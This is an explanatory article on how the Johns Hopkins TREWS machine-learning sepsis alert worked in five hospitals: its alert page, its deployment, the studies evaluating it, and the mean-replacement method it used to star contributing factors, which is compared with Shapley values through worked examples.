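# How clinicians used the contributing-factor display in the Johns Hopkins TREWS sepsis alerts

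## The sepsis alert and the hospitals that used it

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a machine-learning program that monitors hospital patients' electronic health records and raises an alert when a patient seems to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University built it, and the Johns Hopkins Health System began using it routinely at five hospitals in the Maryland and Washington, D.C. area in 2018 and 2019. Opening an alert brings up a page that lists the measurements behind the patient's risk score, with stars beside the most important ones. Such lists address a common worry that doctors will hesitate to act on a warning from medical AI if they cannot follow the reasoning behind it. Judging how much the physicians and nurses at Johns Hopkins used the list requires some knowledge of what the alert was for, what it replaced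 and how the hospitals introduced it.

### Sepsis and the timing of antibiotics

Sepsis occurs when the body's uncontrolled response to an infection damages its organs, and it can kill within hours. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that roughly 1.7 million adults in the United States develop sepsis each year and about 270,000 of them die, according to Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent* (2022).

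Doctors have no test that settles whether a patient has sepsis. According to *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance*, a 2025 paper on sepsis prediction, a consensus conference in 1991 defined sepsis as a presumed infection together with at least two of four signs: an abnormally high or low temperature, a fast heart rate, fast breathing and an abnormal white blood cell count. These are the criteria for systemic inflammatory response syndrome, or SIRS. They detect inflammation reasonably well, but many conditions other than infection also cause it, and a second conference in 2001 added further symptoms and signs of organ dysfunction to the list. Clinicians still have to weigh all the evidence together, and the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which publishes international treatment guidelines, advises them not to rule sepsis in or out on any single biomarker or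 diagnostic test.

Speed matters because antibiotics attack the infection that drives sepsis. The effect of each hour's delay is less certain than commonly quoted figures suggest. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, a 2026 news report, repeats an estimate that each hour of delay can reduce survival by 8%, but the Surviving Sepsis Campaign rates the evidence behind its own antibiotic deadlines as very low certainty. The Campaign still recommends giving antibiotics immediately, ideally within one hour, for septic shock (sepsis with a dangerous fall in blood pressure) and for probable or definite sepsis without shock. When sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, it recommends investigating quickly and, if the concern persists, giving antibiotics within three hours of first suspecting sepsis. If infection looks unlikely, it recommends holding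 off on antibiotics and continuing to monitor the patient.

That graded advice is fairly new. Kathryn Pendleton, who directs a medical intensive care unit, told CHEST Physician in 2026 that the guidelines had "backed off a bit" from insisting on antibiotics within the first hour. Antibiotics have side effects, and needless use breeds resistant bacteria, so a sepsis alert can do harm by prompting clinicians to treat patients who don't need it, as well as by missing patients who do.

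In *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021) counted a response to an alert as timely if it came within three hours. They took this window from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines in use at the time and from SEP-1, the quality measure the US government uses to assess hospitals' sepsis care.

### The alert that TREWS replaced

The first hospital to use TREWS already had a sepsis alert, which its clinicians disliked. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 of them for *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, which describes the older alert as a fixed rule in the hospital's record software, which was made by Epic. A pop-up box appeared whenever a patient met at least two of the four SIRS criteria and one of the SEP-1 criteria for organ dysfunction.

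Other hospitals ran similar rules. Nguyen, Mwakalindile and colleagues (2014), in *Automated electronic medical record sepsis detection in the emergency department*, tested one at an urban emergency department with 64,000 visits a year. The organ-dysfunction half of that rule required a systolic blood pressure of 90 or below, or a raised level of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. Such a rule can flag a patient who has no infection, because internal bleeding can also cause a racing heart, rapid breathing and low blood pressure.

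The interviewees complained about the old alert's false alarms and, more strongly, about its repetition. The pop-up came back for the same patient even when the diagnosis was already clear. One physician found it irritating that the alert "kept telling you to reorder lactate" whenever anyone looked at the chart, even after a provider had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. (Here and in the TREWS studies, a provider is a physician or an advanced practice provider, such as a nurse practitioner, who can evaluate an alert and order treatment.) The hospital switched off the old alert once TREWS was in place.

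All the interviewees preferred TREWS to the pop-up, which counts in its favor, but the pop-up was easy to improve on. The size of the improvement is unknown because the records of the old alerts were not available for comparison. In the interview paper, Henry and colleagues instead cite evaluations of similar criteria at other hospitals, where fewer than 20% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. Bayesian Health, the company that sells TREWS, claimed a tenfold cut in false alerts in a press release, Scientific American reported. Without records of the old alerts, that figure cannot come from a direct before-and-after count at this hospital.

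### What TREWS reads and when it alerts

Older rule-based alerts check each measurement against a fixed cut-off, whereas TREWS combines many measurements into one risk score, using patterns learned from five years of records at three hospitals. Its inputs are laboratory results, vital signs, clinical notes, and the patient's medication, procedure and medical history. The model is designed to use this history to account for chronic illnesses that can look like sepsis. A patient with long-standing kidney disease, for example, will have abnormal kidney tests even without sepsis.

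The developers left antibiotics out of the medication history, probably because doctors order them when they already suspect an infection. A model that used those orders could score well on past data just by detecting the doctor's suspicion. Leaving antibiotics out reduces this problem but may not eliminate it, since notes and procedures may also reflect that suspicion.

Clinicians' feedback also shaped the timing of alerts. Physicians wanted to be able to check a warning against the patient's condition, which they couldn't do before any symptoms were visible. At the first hospital, the developers therefore held each alert until the record showed some indicator of organ dysfunction, giving up some of the early warning that people usually want from a prediction model.

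All five hospitals ran the same model with the same parameters, the numbers it uses to turn a patient's data into a score. Only the threshold, the score at which an alert fires, differed. Before each launch, the team ran the model on that hospital's past data and picked the threshold that would have flagged 80% of patients with sepsis, a *sensitivity* of 80%. Sensitivity in live use was close to that target. Henry and colleagues reported in the 2021 preprint that TREWS flagged 8,033 of 9,805 sepsis cases, or 82%.

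*Precision* is the share of alerts that concern patients who really have the condition. Busy doctors notice when it is low because they get many false alarms. Lowering the alert threshold raises sensitivity but usually lowers precision, and the loss is steep because sepsis is rare. TREWS screened 469,419 encounters (an encounter is one emergency visit or hospital stay), of which only 2.1% involved sepsis. It flagged 31,591 encounters, of which 8,033 involved sepsis and 23,558 did not. These false alarms were only about 5% of all the encounters without sepsis, but they outnumbered the true cases flagged by nearly three to one, so precision by this count was about 25%.

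The preprint emphasises a higher figure, the 38% of evaluated alerts that providers confirmed as sepsis. It differs from the 25% because it relies on what providers decided at the time, not on a retrospective sepsis label. The researchers assigned that label by computer, looking for symptoms and orders that pointed to a suspected infection within 48 hours of acute organ dysfunction.

Neither way of judging the alerts is fully reliable. The label depends partly on what doctors ordered, which makes it especially weak for measuring sensitivity. A doctor who responds to an alert by ordering tests for infection helps create the label that later counts the alert as correct. A case of sepsis that nobody suspected may get no label and so never be counted as a miss. The true sensitivity could therefore be somewhat lower than 82%.

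TREWS compares well with other sepsis warning systems. Henry and colleagues contrast it with one of the most widely deployed, which had a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 2.4% in an outside evaluation. The difference in sensitivity is hard to dismiss, but the precision figures are not directly comparable because the 2.4% counted only alerts within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis.

### How the hospitals introduced it

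The rollout began at a 285-bed non-teaching community hospital. The interview paper does not name it, but the dates match those of Howard County General Hospital in Columbia, Maryland, where two of the paper's authors worked. TREWS ran only in the emergency department from November 2017 to March 2018, while the team verified the installation and refined the model and its workflow, then went live on all the inpatient units in March 2018. The other hospitals followed over about the next 14 months. The response-log preprint bases each hospital's start date for counting alerts on when TREWS became active there.

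| Hospital | Type | Start of study data | Months of data to 31 March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard County General Hospital | Community | 1 April 2018 | 24 |
| Suburban Hospital | Community | 1 October 2018 | 18 |
| Bayview Medical Center | Academic | 1 February 2019 | 14 |
| Johns Hopkins Hospital | Academic | 1 April 2019 | 12 |
| Sibley Memorial Hospital | Community | 1 May 2019 | 11 |

Each site introduced TREWS in the same steps. First the system ran silently while the technical team watched how many alerts it would have produced for different groups of patients. Meanwhile, educators, including site clinicians and members of the development team, met with staff to explain the tool. They also recruited clinical champions, local doctors and nurses who would vouch for the system and help colleagues use it. Some users then piloted TREWS before it went live in all units. Afterwards, the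 technical and clinical teams monitored each unit through weekly emails on alert volume, performance and use.

Staff at the first hospital also had a good deal of personal contact with the team. The training sessions covered how the developers had built and validated the model, what information it used and how to use the page. Team members went to staff meetings and met individual users on request, and a feedback button let anyone ask why the system had behaved as it did. Clinicians told the interviewers that they valued being able to question design choices and have the interface and the alert's sensitivity adjusted to their setting.

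Few hospital alerts are introduced with so much support. That support also makes it harder to tell why clinicians took to this one, because they got the list of starred measurements at the same time as the training, the champions, a better model and the end of the hated pop-up.

### The three studies and their authors

Most of what researchers know about TREWS in use comes from three studies. For the interview study, researchers interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses at the first hospital between October 2018 and April 2019. The response-log study analysed how 1,965 providers at all five hospitals responded to alerts up to March 2020. It appeared as a preprint in July 2021 and in a peer-reviewed journal a year later. The patient-outcome study examined whether patients with sepsis fared better when a provider confirmed their alert within three hours.

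The response-log and outcome studies compare patients whose providers responded differently to the alerts. Those responses weren't assigned at random, so the studies are open to *confounding*, in which a third factor affects both the thing under study and the outcome, so that the two go together even if neither causes the other. For example, a provider who sees a patient with a high fever and obvious pneumonia may confirm the alert and order antibiotics at once, but might have ordered them just as fast without the alert. Researchers can adjust for differences that the record captures, such as age or severity of illness, but not for how the patient looked to the doctor at the bedside.

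The studies also share authors. Five of the interview paper's nine authors (Katharine Henry, Anirudh Sridharan, Robert Linton, Albert Wu and Suchi Saria) also co-wrote the response-log preprint. Saria, whose laboratory at Johns Hopkins began work on the algorithm in 2015, worked on the outcome study too. She founded Bayesian Health and was its chief executive when the results came out. According to the preprint's disclosure statement, Henry, Saria and Johns Hopkins University are entitled to a share of revenue under a licence agreement with the company, and Saria and the university own equity in it. The university, which itself stood to gain, reviewed and approved this arrangement under its own conflict-of-interest policies.

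People with a stake in the product helped to design both the interview study and the response-log study. The authors disclosed these interests, which do not make the results wrong. Researchers from other universities also had a real part in the interview study. All its authors wrote the interview guide together, and Rachel Kornfield of Northwestern University trained the two colleagues who coded the transcripts with her. Mark Sendak, a physician at Duke who works on a similar system called Sepsis Watch, praised the research in Scientific American but hoped for standardised trials with guidance from partners with no stake in the outcome.

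On 30 April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) cleared the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device for sale, having found it substantially equivalent to a sepsis product already on the market. Medical Device Network describes the device as a portion of the TREWS platform and reported in May that Bayesian Health was waiting to hear whether Medicare would pay hospitals extra for using it. The commercial version uses 115 pieces of patient information and still summarizes for clinicians the factors that may have contributed to each flag.

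## What the alert page showed and asked

A TREWS alert appeared as an icon, for example in the clinician's on-screen list of patients, and clicking it opened a page within the patient's chart. In a fictional example, Mrs. Hale, a 76-year-old with long-standing heart failure, comes to the emergency department weak and short of breath. Her pulse is 112, her white blood cell count is slightly high, and her blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, is twice her usual level. Her nurse and physician have the same options that the real page offered.

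### An alert that did not interrupt

TREWS flags Mrs. Hale with an icon, without a pop-up or a page. In the response-log preprint, Henry and colleagues say this passive design is meant to limit interruptions and alert fatigue, the tendency of staff to tune out alerts when they see too many. A physician halfway through another patient's prescription can finish it and keep using the record software without ever responding to the icon.

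The drawback of an icon is that staff see it only if they look at the screen. Emergency department staff use the record software more consistently than ward staff, and the preprint suggests this as one reason they may have been more likely to see alerts and respond.

Providers could record on the page whether they believed the patient currently had sepsis, but this was also optional. They could act on an alert without using the page at all. For example, Mrs. Hale's physician might notice the icon, examine her and order antibiotics in the usual way. The alert would have prompted her treatment, but the researchers' logs would contain no evaluation.

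Henry and colleagues acknowledge this gap but still treat recorded evaluations as a strong proxy for use of the system, because providers entered one for 89% of alerts. That seems fair for overall use, but for the remaining 11%, the logs don't show which alerts providers ignored and which they acted on without recording an answer. Although the software made answering optional, the project teams tracked each unit's use in weekly emails, so some clinicians may have felt that their colleagues expected an answer.

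### Sections for nurses and providers

The alert page had sections for nursing assessment, provider evaluation and treatment management. Henry and colleagues report in the interview paper that everyone could see all three sections, but what a person could do on the page depended on their role. The display also changed with the patient's status.

A nurse could screen an alert before a provider looked at it, and could escalate it if the patient had signs of a new or worsening infection or a change in mental state. This check could add information that the model didn't have. For example, a nurse might notice that a patient doesn't know what day it is, and learn from her daughter that she was clear that morning. Sudden confusion can be a sign of sepsis, and a nurse at the bedside may well notice it before anyone enters it in the record.

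Only providers could record whether a patient had sepsis and place orders through the treatment section. The nurse's screening was optional, so a physician who saw the icon first could go straight to the evaluation.

The treatment section showed which sepsis treatments the patient had already received and let the provider order others. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Early-Warning Algorithm Targeting Sepsis Deployed at Johns Hopkins* (2019) lists prescribing antibiotics and requesting blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood, as examples of steps that TREWS prompted. Katharine Henry, then a graduate student on the project, told the magazine that hospitals had traditionally struggled to complete every sepsis treatment within the first three hours. Even when nobody doubts the diagnosis, a physician may order antibiotics promptly and then lose track of a blood test, and a shared list of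 the remaining steps can help with that.

This makes it hard to credit the page's explanations for its popularity. A clinician might have opened the page to read why the alert had fired, or just as well to place an order or check whether a colleague had already done so.

### Stars, organ-dysfunction indicators and probabilities

Three kinds of information on the page are easy to confuse, partly because the same blood test could contribute to more than one. The table shows how each might look for Mrs. Hale.

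| Information on the page | Invented example | What it meant | What the provider did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starred measurements | Pulse and creatinine | These values were among the most important to her current risk score | Read it, if they wished |
| Organ-dysfunction indicators | Creatinine at twice its usual level | One of her organs may be failing | Reviewed it when dismissing the alert, and rejected it if sepsis was not the cause |
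| Probabilities | 40% for sepsis, 10% for death | The system's estimates of how likely each was | Read it, if they wished |

The alert page listed the measurements that the model used, with their values, and starred the most important ones. The software picked these by estimating, for each measurement, how much the risk score would change if its value were average. Providers saw no numbers for importance, so they could not tell whether one starred measurement mattered slightly more than another or ten times as much.

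A star described a measurement's part in calculating the score and was not itself a medical finding. An organ-dysfunction indicator described something that might be wrong with the patient. Mrs. Hale's creatinine could be starred and also appear as an indicator. Her physician might accept that it had raised her score but conclude that her kidneys were working poorly because her weak heart was pumping too little blood to them. The star would then be accurate, and the kidney problem would be real but unrelated to sepsis.

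According to Johns Hopkins Medicine, the algorithm accounted for chronic illness and checked whether an acute condition, such as kidney failure, could explain a patient's symptoms. The provider could still overrule it by rejecting an indicator on the alert page.

The probabilities showed how large the risk was but not why. The two figures could also differ, since a patient with severe heart failure may be quite likely to die but unlikely to have sepsis. Neither figure was a diagnosis, and most flagged patients did not have sepsis.

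### Confirming, dismissing or pausing

Mrs. Hale's physician opens the page and cannot decide on a diagnosis. Pneumonia would explain her breathlessness, pulse and white cell count, but worsening heart failure could explain much of this too. A chest X-ray should help, and the physician can pause the alert for the half hour the result will take.

The pause meant providers didn't have to guess. It also affects how to read the preprint's figures, because the researchers counted only a confirmation or a dismissal as an evaluation. A provider who paused an alert after ten minutes and confirmed it four hours later would be counted as missing the three-hour window, despite responding to the alert almost at once.

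If the X-ray shows pneumonia, the physician confirms the alert by entering the lungs as the suspected source of infection. Sepsis requires an infection, and the physician has to supply that part of the diagnosis. The likely source also helps the physician choose an antibiotic. The physician can then enter orders in the treatment section on the same page.

Confirming an alert was tied to starting a standard package of sepsis treatment. That package can include large volumes of intravenous fluid, which may be too much for the heart of a patient like Mrs. Hale. Henry and colleagues suspected that providers might dismiss alerts on such patients to avoid the fluid requirement. They tested for this among patients with heart failure, chronic kidney disease or chronic lung disease, and found no significant link with dismissal. Still, a provider could find an alert convincing and dismiss it for another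 reason.

Suppose instead that the X-ray shows fluid from heart failure and no sign of pneumonia, and nothing else points to an infection. To dismiss the alert, the physician first records that Mrs. Hale has no new or worsening infection, then reviews the organ-dysfunction indicators and removes any that are not due to sepsis. The physician removes the creatinine result, attributing it to her heart condition.

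To dismiss an alert, a provider had to consider both parts of the sepsis diagnosis, infection and organ damage. The second step could make a provider who had hastily ruled out infection reconsider if they could not explain the organ damage, such as failing kidneys. Even so, Henry and colleagues suspected that providers on busy shifts saw dismissal as quicker than evaluating the patient and completing the related documentation.

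Both answers were about the patient's condition at that moment. The dismissal of Mrs. Hale's alert could have been right when her physician entered it, even if she developed pneumonia two days later.

None of these steps required a provider to look at the stars. Providers confirmed an alert by naming a source of infection and dismissed it by assessing infection and organ dysfunction. A physician could do either carefully from the bedside examination and test results, without reading the list of measurements behind the score. The high rate of recorded evaluations is good evidence that providers used the page, but we can't tell from it how many used the explanation of the score.

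### Waiting for organ dysfunction

The first hospital held alerts until organ dysfunction appeared, a rule that followed early feedback from clinicians and the quality and safety team. In the interview paper, Henry and colleagues explain that providers normally look for specific symptoms before starting treatment under the guidelines, so they may reject a warning that comes too early to check and trust the next one less.

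Suppose Mrs. Hale's pulse and medical history push her score over the threshold at one o'clock, but the laboratory doesn't report her creatinine until three. TREWS holds the alert until then. The wait may delay her antibiotics by two hours if she has pneumonia, but it spares her physician an alert with little evidence behind it if she doesn't.

The delay depends on the hospital as well as the disease, because TREWS can find an abnormal blood result only after someone has ordered the test and the laboratory has reported it. Mrs. Hale's kidneys could have been failing since the morning without TREWS detecting it.

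An early version of the algorithm, which researchers developed on intensive care records to predict septic shock, identified patients a median of 28 hours before shock began. About two-thirds of those patients had no sepsis-related organ dysfunction yet, so a rule like the one at the first hospital would have delayed their alerts. Shock usually comes after organs have begun to fail, so much of the warning time could have remained even with the delay. Measuring how long the rule actually delayed alerts would require comparing when each patient's score first crossed the threshold with when the alert appeared, and Henry and colleagues report no such comparison.

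The researchers think the delay before alerts probably helped clinicians accept the system. That is plausible, but everyone they interviewed used the version with the delay, so there was no group receiving earlier alerts for comparison.

Holding back the earliest warnings may also have made it harder for clinicians to accept them, because they had few chances to see whether those warnings would have been right. When interviewers asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms were apparent, some clinicians suggested evidence from clinical trials. Others said that seeing a patient develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert might persuade them.

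The TREWS alert came only after a patient showed signs of organ dysfunction, which is part of what defines sepsis. This is hard to reconcile with what Henry told Johns Hopkins Medicine in 2019, that the system caught more than 80% of sepsis patients "before the onset of sepsis catches them". The alert could still have come before anyone suspected an infection, which would be useful but is a more modest claim.

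A later article, Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Study Shows Johns Hopkins AI System Catches Sepsis Sooner*, reports that in the most severe cases TREWS detected sepsis nearly six hours earlier, on average, than traditional methods. If so, alerting only after organ dysfunction still left useful extra time for some of the sickest patients. But the figure comes from the institution that developed the system. It also measures when the software detected sepsis, and patients benefited from the earlier detection only if someone noticed the icon and acted on it.

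## How the starred factors were chosen

To choose which measurements to star, the TREWS software replaced each of a patient's measurements in turn with the patient population's average and recalculated the risk of sepsis. Henry and colleagues describe the method briefly in the interview paper, but give no reason for choosing it and no rule for how many measurements got a star.

### Replacing one measurement at a time

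Let f stand for the model and x for the full list of one patient's measurements, so that f(x) is the patient's predicted risk. One item on the list, such as the heart rate, is x_j. Its importance is then:

importance of measurement j = | f(x) − f(x with x_j set to its mean) |

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the change in risk counts, whether the risk rises or falls. The software ranked the measurements by this number and starred the top ones, but didn't show clinicians the ranking.

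The calculation is specific to each patient's score, so a heart rate of 110 might get a star for one patient but not for another whose other results are worse.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 explanation methods that, like the one in TREWS, measure an input's influence by removing it and checking how the model's output changes. One of them blanks out part of a photograph to see whether an image classifier changes its answer. Most models can't make a prediction with an input missing, so the method needs a substitute for the missing value, and TREWS used the mean.

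A value can get a star without crossing any clinical limit if it is far enough from the mean to move the score. A clearly abnormal value can go without a star if other values moved the score more. Some clinicians mistakenly assumed that TREWS checked each value against a cut-off, and a page of stars could easily have encouraged that belief.

### A worked example

TREWS had many inputs, but an invented model with three is enough to show the method. It is a logistic model, which adds up a contribution from each measurement and converts the total into a probability. The total is in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the chance of sepsis divided by the chance of no sepsis:

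log-odds = −3 + 0.9 × (lactate − 1.5) + 0.04 × (heart rate − 85) + 0.5 × (creatinine − 1)

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

The numbers subtracted inside the brackets are the population means. A patient who is average on all three measurements has log-odds of −3, or a 4.7% risk.

Now take a patient with a lactate of 3.5, a heart rate of 110 and a creatinine of 2. The lactate adds 1.8 to the log-odds, the heart rate adds 1.0 and the creatinine adds 0.5. The total comes to 0.3, a risk of 57.4%. The table shows what happens when each value in turn goes back to its mean while the other two stay as they were. (A few figures look 0.1 out because of rounding.)

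| Value replaced | Log-odds | Risk | Fall in risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 57.4% | – |
| Lactate, 3.5 to 1.5 | −1.5 | 18.2% | 39.2 |
| Heart rate, 110 to 85 | −0.7 | 33.2% | 24.3 |
| Creatinine, 2 to 1 | −0.2 | 45.0% | 12.4 |

If the page starred two measurements, they would be lactate and heart rate. Creatinine would have no star, although it is twice the average and the risk would be 12 points lower without it.

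The unstarred values can matter more than this when the model has more inputs. Suppose it also used twenty other measurements, all slightly abnormal and each adding 0.1 to the log-odds. Together they would add 2.0, more than the lactate does, but each would rank below the creatinine. A clinician who looked only at the stars would miss the largest part of the explanation, which is the combined effect of these slight abnormalities.

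The real model is more complicated than this one. Henry and colleagues say that it identifies several types of sepsis from the data, so a given rise in lactate may well affect the predicted risk more in some patients than in others. The replacement test still works on such a model because it needs only the risk before and after the swap, but its results are harder to interpret. Most of the difficulties below come from the way measurements combine. They are properties of the method, and Henry and colleagues do not report how often, if ever, any of them produced a misleading star in TREWS.

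### Why the changes do not add up

The falls in the table add up to 75.9 points, but the patient's risk is only 52.7 points above the average patient's 4.7%, so the falls can't be shares of the patient's risk.

The mismatch arises because the curve that turns log-odds into risk is flat when the risk is very low and steepest around 50%. Each replacement starts from 57.4%, with the other two abnormal values still in place, so it moves the risk along the steep part of the curve. Starting from the average patient and making one value abnormal at a time gives the opposite error. The lactate alone raises the risk by only 18.4 points, and the three separate rises add up to much less than the true total.

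*Shapley values* divide the total exactly. They come from cooperative game theory, where they split a group's earnings among its members according to what each contributed. The calculation starts with the average patient and substitutes the three real values one at a time, recording how much each raises the risk. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the results for each measurement.

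Three measurements can be ordered in six ways. The lactate adds 18.4 points in the two orders where it comes first and 39.2 in the two where it comes last. It adds 33.1 when it follows only the heart rate and 25.6 when it follows only the creatinine. Its average contribution across the six orders is 29.0 points.

| Measurement | Fall when replaced by its mean | Rise when added to an average patient | Shapley value |
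|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 39.2 | 18.4 | 29.0 |
| Heart rate | 24.3 | 7.2 | 15.9 |
| Creatinine | 12.4 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| Total | 75.9 | 28.4 | 52.7 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the actual difference of 52.7 points. Covert and colleagues call this property efficiency and explain that it distinguishes Shapley values from simpler methods that add or remove one input at a time.

However, all three methods rank the measurements in the same order, so they would give this patient the same stars. The main advantage of Shapley values is that the shares add up, but TREWS didn't show users the shares, so they would not have benefited from this.

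Shapley values also take far more computing than mean replacement, which needs one extra prediction per measurement. An exact Shapley calculation can need a prediction for every possible combination of measurements, which is eight for three measurements but more than a billion for thirty. Practical versions use shortcuts, such as sampling some of the combinations. Speed may have been a reason to prefer mean replacement for an alert that runs all day on every patient, though this is a guess.

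### When two abnormal values point the same way

Mean replacement can also rank factors wrongly, most clearly when either of two abnormal values raises the risk as much as both together. For example, a hypothetical model might put the risk at 60% if the patient has high lactate, low blood pressure or both, and at 10% otherwise. A fast heart rate adds 2 percentage points in either case, so a patient with all three has a risk of 62%.

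Replacing the lactate with its mean leaves the risk at 62% because the blood pressure is still low. Replacing the blood pressure instead also leaves the risk at 62%, because the lactate is still high. Both measurements therefore have an importance of zero and get no star, although together they account for nearly all the risk. The star goes to the heart rate, which ranks first with an importance of 2 points.

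In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) illustrate the problem with a small network in which either of two inputs is enough to produce the full output. When both are present, changing just one has no effect. They warn that methods that alter one input at a time may underestimate the importance of inputs whose effect has already reached its limit.

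This problem is milder in the logistic example above, where each measurement makes its own fixed contribution to the log-odds. Replacing an abnormal value therefore always changes the risk at least a little. In a very sick patient the changes may all be small, because the curve flattens again near 100%, but their order stays the same as long as every value raises the risk.

A model of real sepsis could fall anywhere between these two examples. Failing circulation tends to disturb several measurements at once, so a doctor's suspicion and a model's score may both rest on overlapping findings. The more the findings overlap, the less the score changes when any one of them returns to average.

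Shapley values handle the extreme case better. They would give the lactate and the blood pressure 25 points each and the heart rate 2, which matches most people's idea of what drove the score. But they are not a safe standard for judging every other method. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs cases in which an irrelevant input gets a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), also lists sensitivity to correlated inputs among the reported weaknesses of Shapley values, and medical measurements are often correlated. Switching to Shapley values would have fixed some misleading stars but might have created others.

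### Values that lower the risk

The formula does not distinguish a factor that raises the risk from one that lowers it. Suppose the patient in the worked example has a heart rate of 60 instead of 110, perhaps because of a drug that slows the heart. Heart rate then lowers the log-odds by 1.0 instead of raising them by 1.0, and the risk falls to 15.4%.

Setting the heart rate to its mean of 85 *raises* the risk to 33.2%, a change of 17.7 points. Setting the lactate to its mean lowers the risk by 12.5 points, so the heart rate ranks first. If the hospital's threshold were low enough for this patient to trigger an alert, the top star would go to the heart rate, even though it lowered the estimated risk more than any other measurement.

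A physician who took every star for a warning sign would think this factor had raised the predicted risk, when it had lowered it. The method could have kept the direction without extra computation. Covert and colleagues' general formula for removing one input gives a positive result if the input raised the prediction and a negative result if it lowered it. The display could show this with an up or down arrow.

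The loss matters less when clinicians already know whether a value suggests higher or lower risk, as with a lactate of 3.5, which is clearly worrying. It matters more for inputs such as a past procedure, which might raise the score by marking the patient as frail or lower it by offering another explanation for an abnormal result. Leaving out risk-lowering values entirely would be wrong, because a physician deciding whether to dismiss an alert may want to know that a reassuring pulse was lowering the score.

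### What the average stands for

The method depends on the mean, which varies with whose measurements are included. For example, doctors tend to order lactate tests for patients they are worried about, so the average of the recorded results would be higher than the average for all patients in the hospital.

Suppose the recorded mean lactate is 2.5 instead of 1.5, and the model is otherwise unchanged. Replacing the first patient's lactate of 3.5 with the mean then lowers the risk by 22.0 points instead of 39.2. Replacing the heart rate still lowers it by 24.3 points, so lactate drops to second place even though nothing about the patient has changed.

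The meaning of a star also depends on the comparison group. A creatinine of 2 is unusual in the general population but may be ordinary among people with long-standing kidney disease. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows a similar effect by comparing an older man first with the general population and then with other older men. It recommends choosing comparison groups by characteristics that people can't change, such as age and sex. Henry and colleagues say only that TREWS used the population mean. A clinician who wants to know why a patient looks worse than yesterday needs a comparison with the patient's own earlier results.

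Replacing a value with the mean is odder for yes-or-no items. If 15% of patients have a history of heart failure, and the software records it as 1 for yes and 0 for no, the mean is 0.15. Replacing Mrs. Hale's 1 with 0.15 gives her a value no patient could have. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a visual equivalent: the average of the photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, is a plain grey rectangle, which doesn't look like a typical photograph.

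Given a value of 0.15, a logistic model produces a risk between those for yes and no. Other models may not, because they were trained only on zeros and ones, which doesn't determine their output for values in between. A more careful method would calculate the risk once with heart failure and once without, then average the two, weighted by how common the condition is.

Replacing one value with an ordinary one can produce an impossible combination if the other values stay the same. For example, if a patient in shock has a blood pressure of 65 over 40 and the average lower reading is 75, replacing only the lower reading gives 65 over 75. This is impossible because the lower reading is the pressure between heartbeats, which can't exceed the pressure during a beat. The model will still return a risk for these values, and the method will use that risk in the ranking.

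Missing tests can also go unstarred. *LiSep LSTM*, a paper on another sepsis model, reports that the early version of TREWS used the population mean when a patient had no recent enough result. Replacing that value with the same mean would not change the score, so a missing lactate could never get a star under that scheme, even if a real result would have changed the score substantially. The deployed system had its own technique for handling missing data, so this may not apply to it.

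Shapley values also need a stand-in value for each input, and the ones calculated above used the same three means. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) compares versions that fill in zeros, means or values drawn from real data, and shows that the choice affects how important each input appears. For tabular data, which is mostly what hospital records provide, *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) found that some stand-ins rarely produced scores that distinguished one input from another.

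### What moves the score and what causes the illness

When the lactate in the worked example is changed from 3.5 to 1.5, the model's risk estimate falls from 57.4% to 18.2%. This drop shows only how the model's output changes with a different input, so it isn't a forecast of what would happen if treatment lowered the lactate.

A drug that slowed the patient's pulse from 110 to 85 would cut the calculated risk to 33.2% without treating any infection. It could even do harm, because the fast heartbeat may be keeping the blood pressure up. A star beside the heart rate means only that the pulse moved the score, not that the pulse caused the illness or that anyone should treat it.

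Unlike an organ-dysfunction indicator, a star doesn't have to mark a current problem. For example, a past illness might get a star because patients with that history develop sepsis more often, even if it has nothing to do with why this patient is ill today.

A star could still help a clinician check an alert. If the top star is next to a creatinine of 20 that someone mistyped for 2.0, the typo probably caused a false alarm. If it is next to a heart rate of 130 that a nurse recorded while the patient was in severe pain, the clinician can take the pulse again. Both checks are quick, but they require the clinician to look at the list.

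## What physicians and nurses said about the explanations

Clinicians at the first hospital to use TREWS had little time to explore the stars, and they did not see understanding the model's calculations as a main reason for using the system. These are the central findings on explanations in an interview study that Henry and colleagues published in July 2022. The clinicians also showed little sign of distrusting warnings whose logic nobody could explain to them, or of resenting software that offered a rival diagnosis. Henry and colleagues had expected otherwise, and other researchers had argued that doctors would distrust such warnings and might resent such software.

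### Who the researchers interviewed

Two graduate research assistants interviewed the 20 clinicians at the hospital, usually at a nurses' station or in an office. The team invited only people who had used TREWS for at least six months. From those who replied and had time, it chose clinicians from a range of units.

| Unit | Physicians | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 4 | 3 |
| Critical care | 4 | 4 |
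| General wards | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 7 |

The interviewers worked from a guide but could follow up on answers. They asked, for example, how people would describe TREWS to a coworker who had never used it, and what information on or off the page they considered when evaluating an alert. People could bring up the stars unprompted when answering the second question, but the paper doesn't report how many did.

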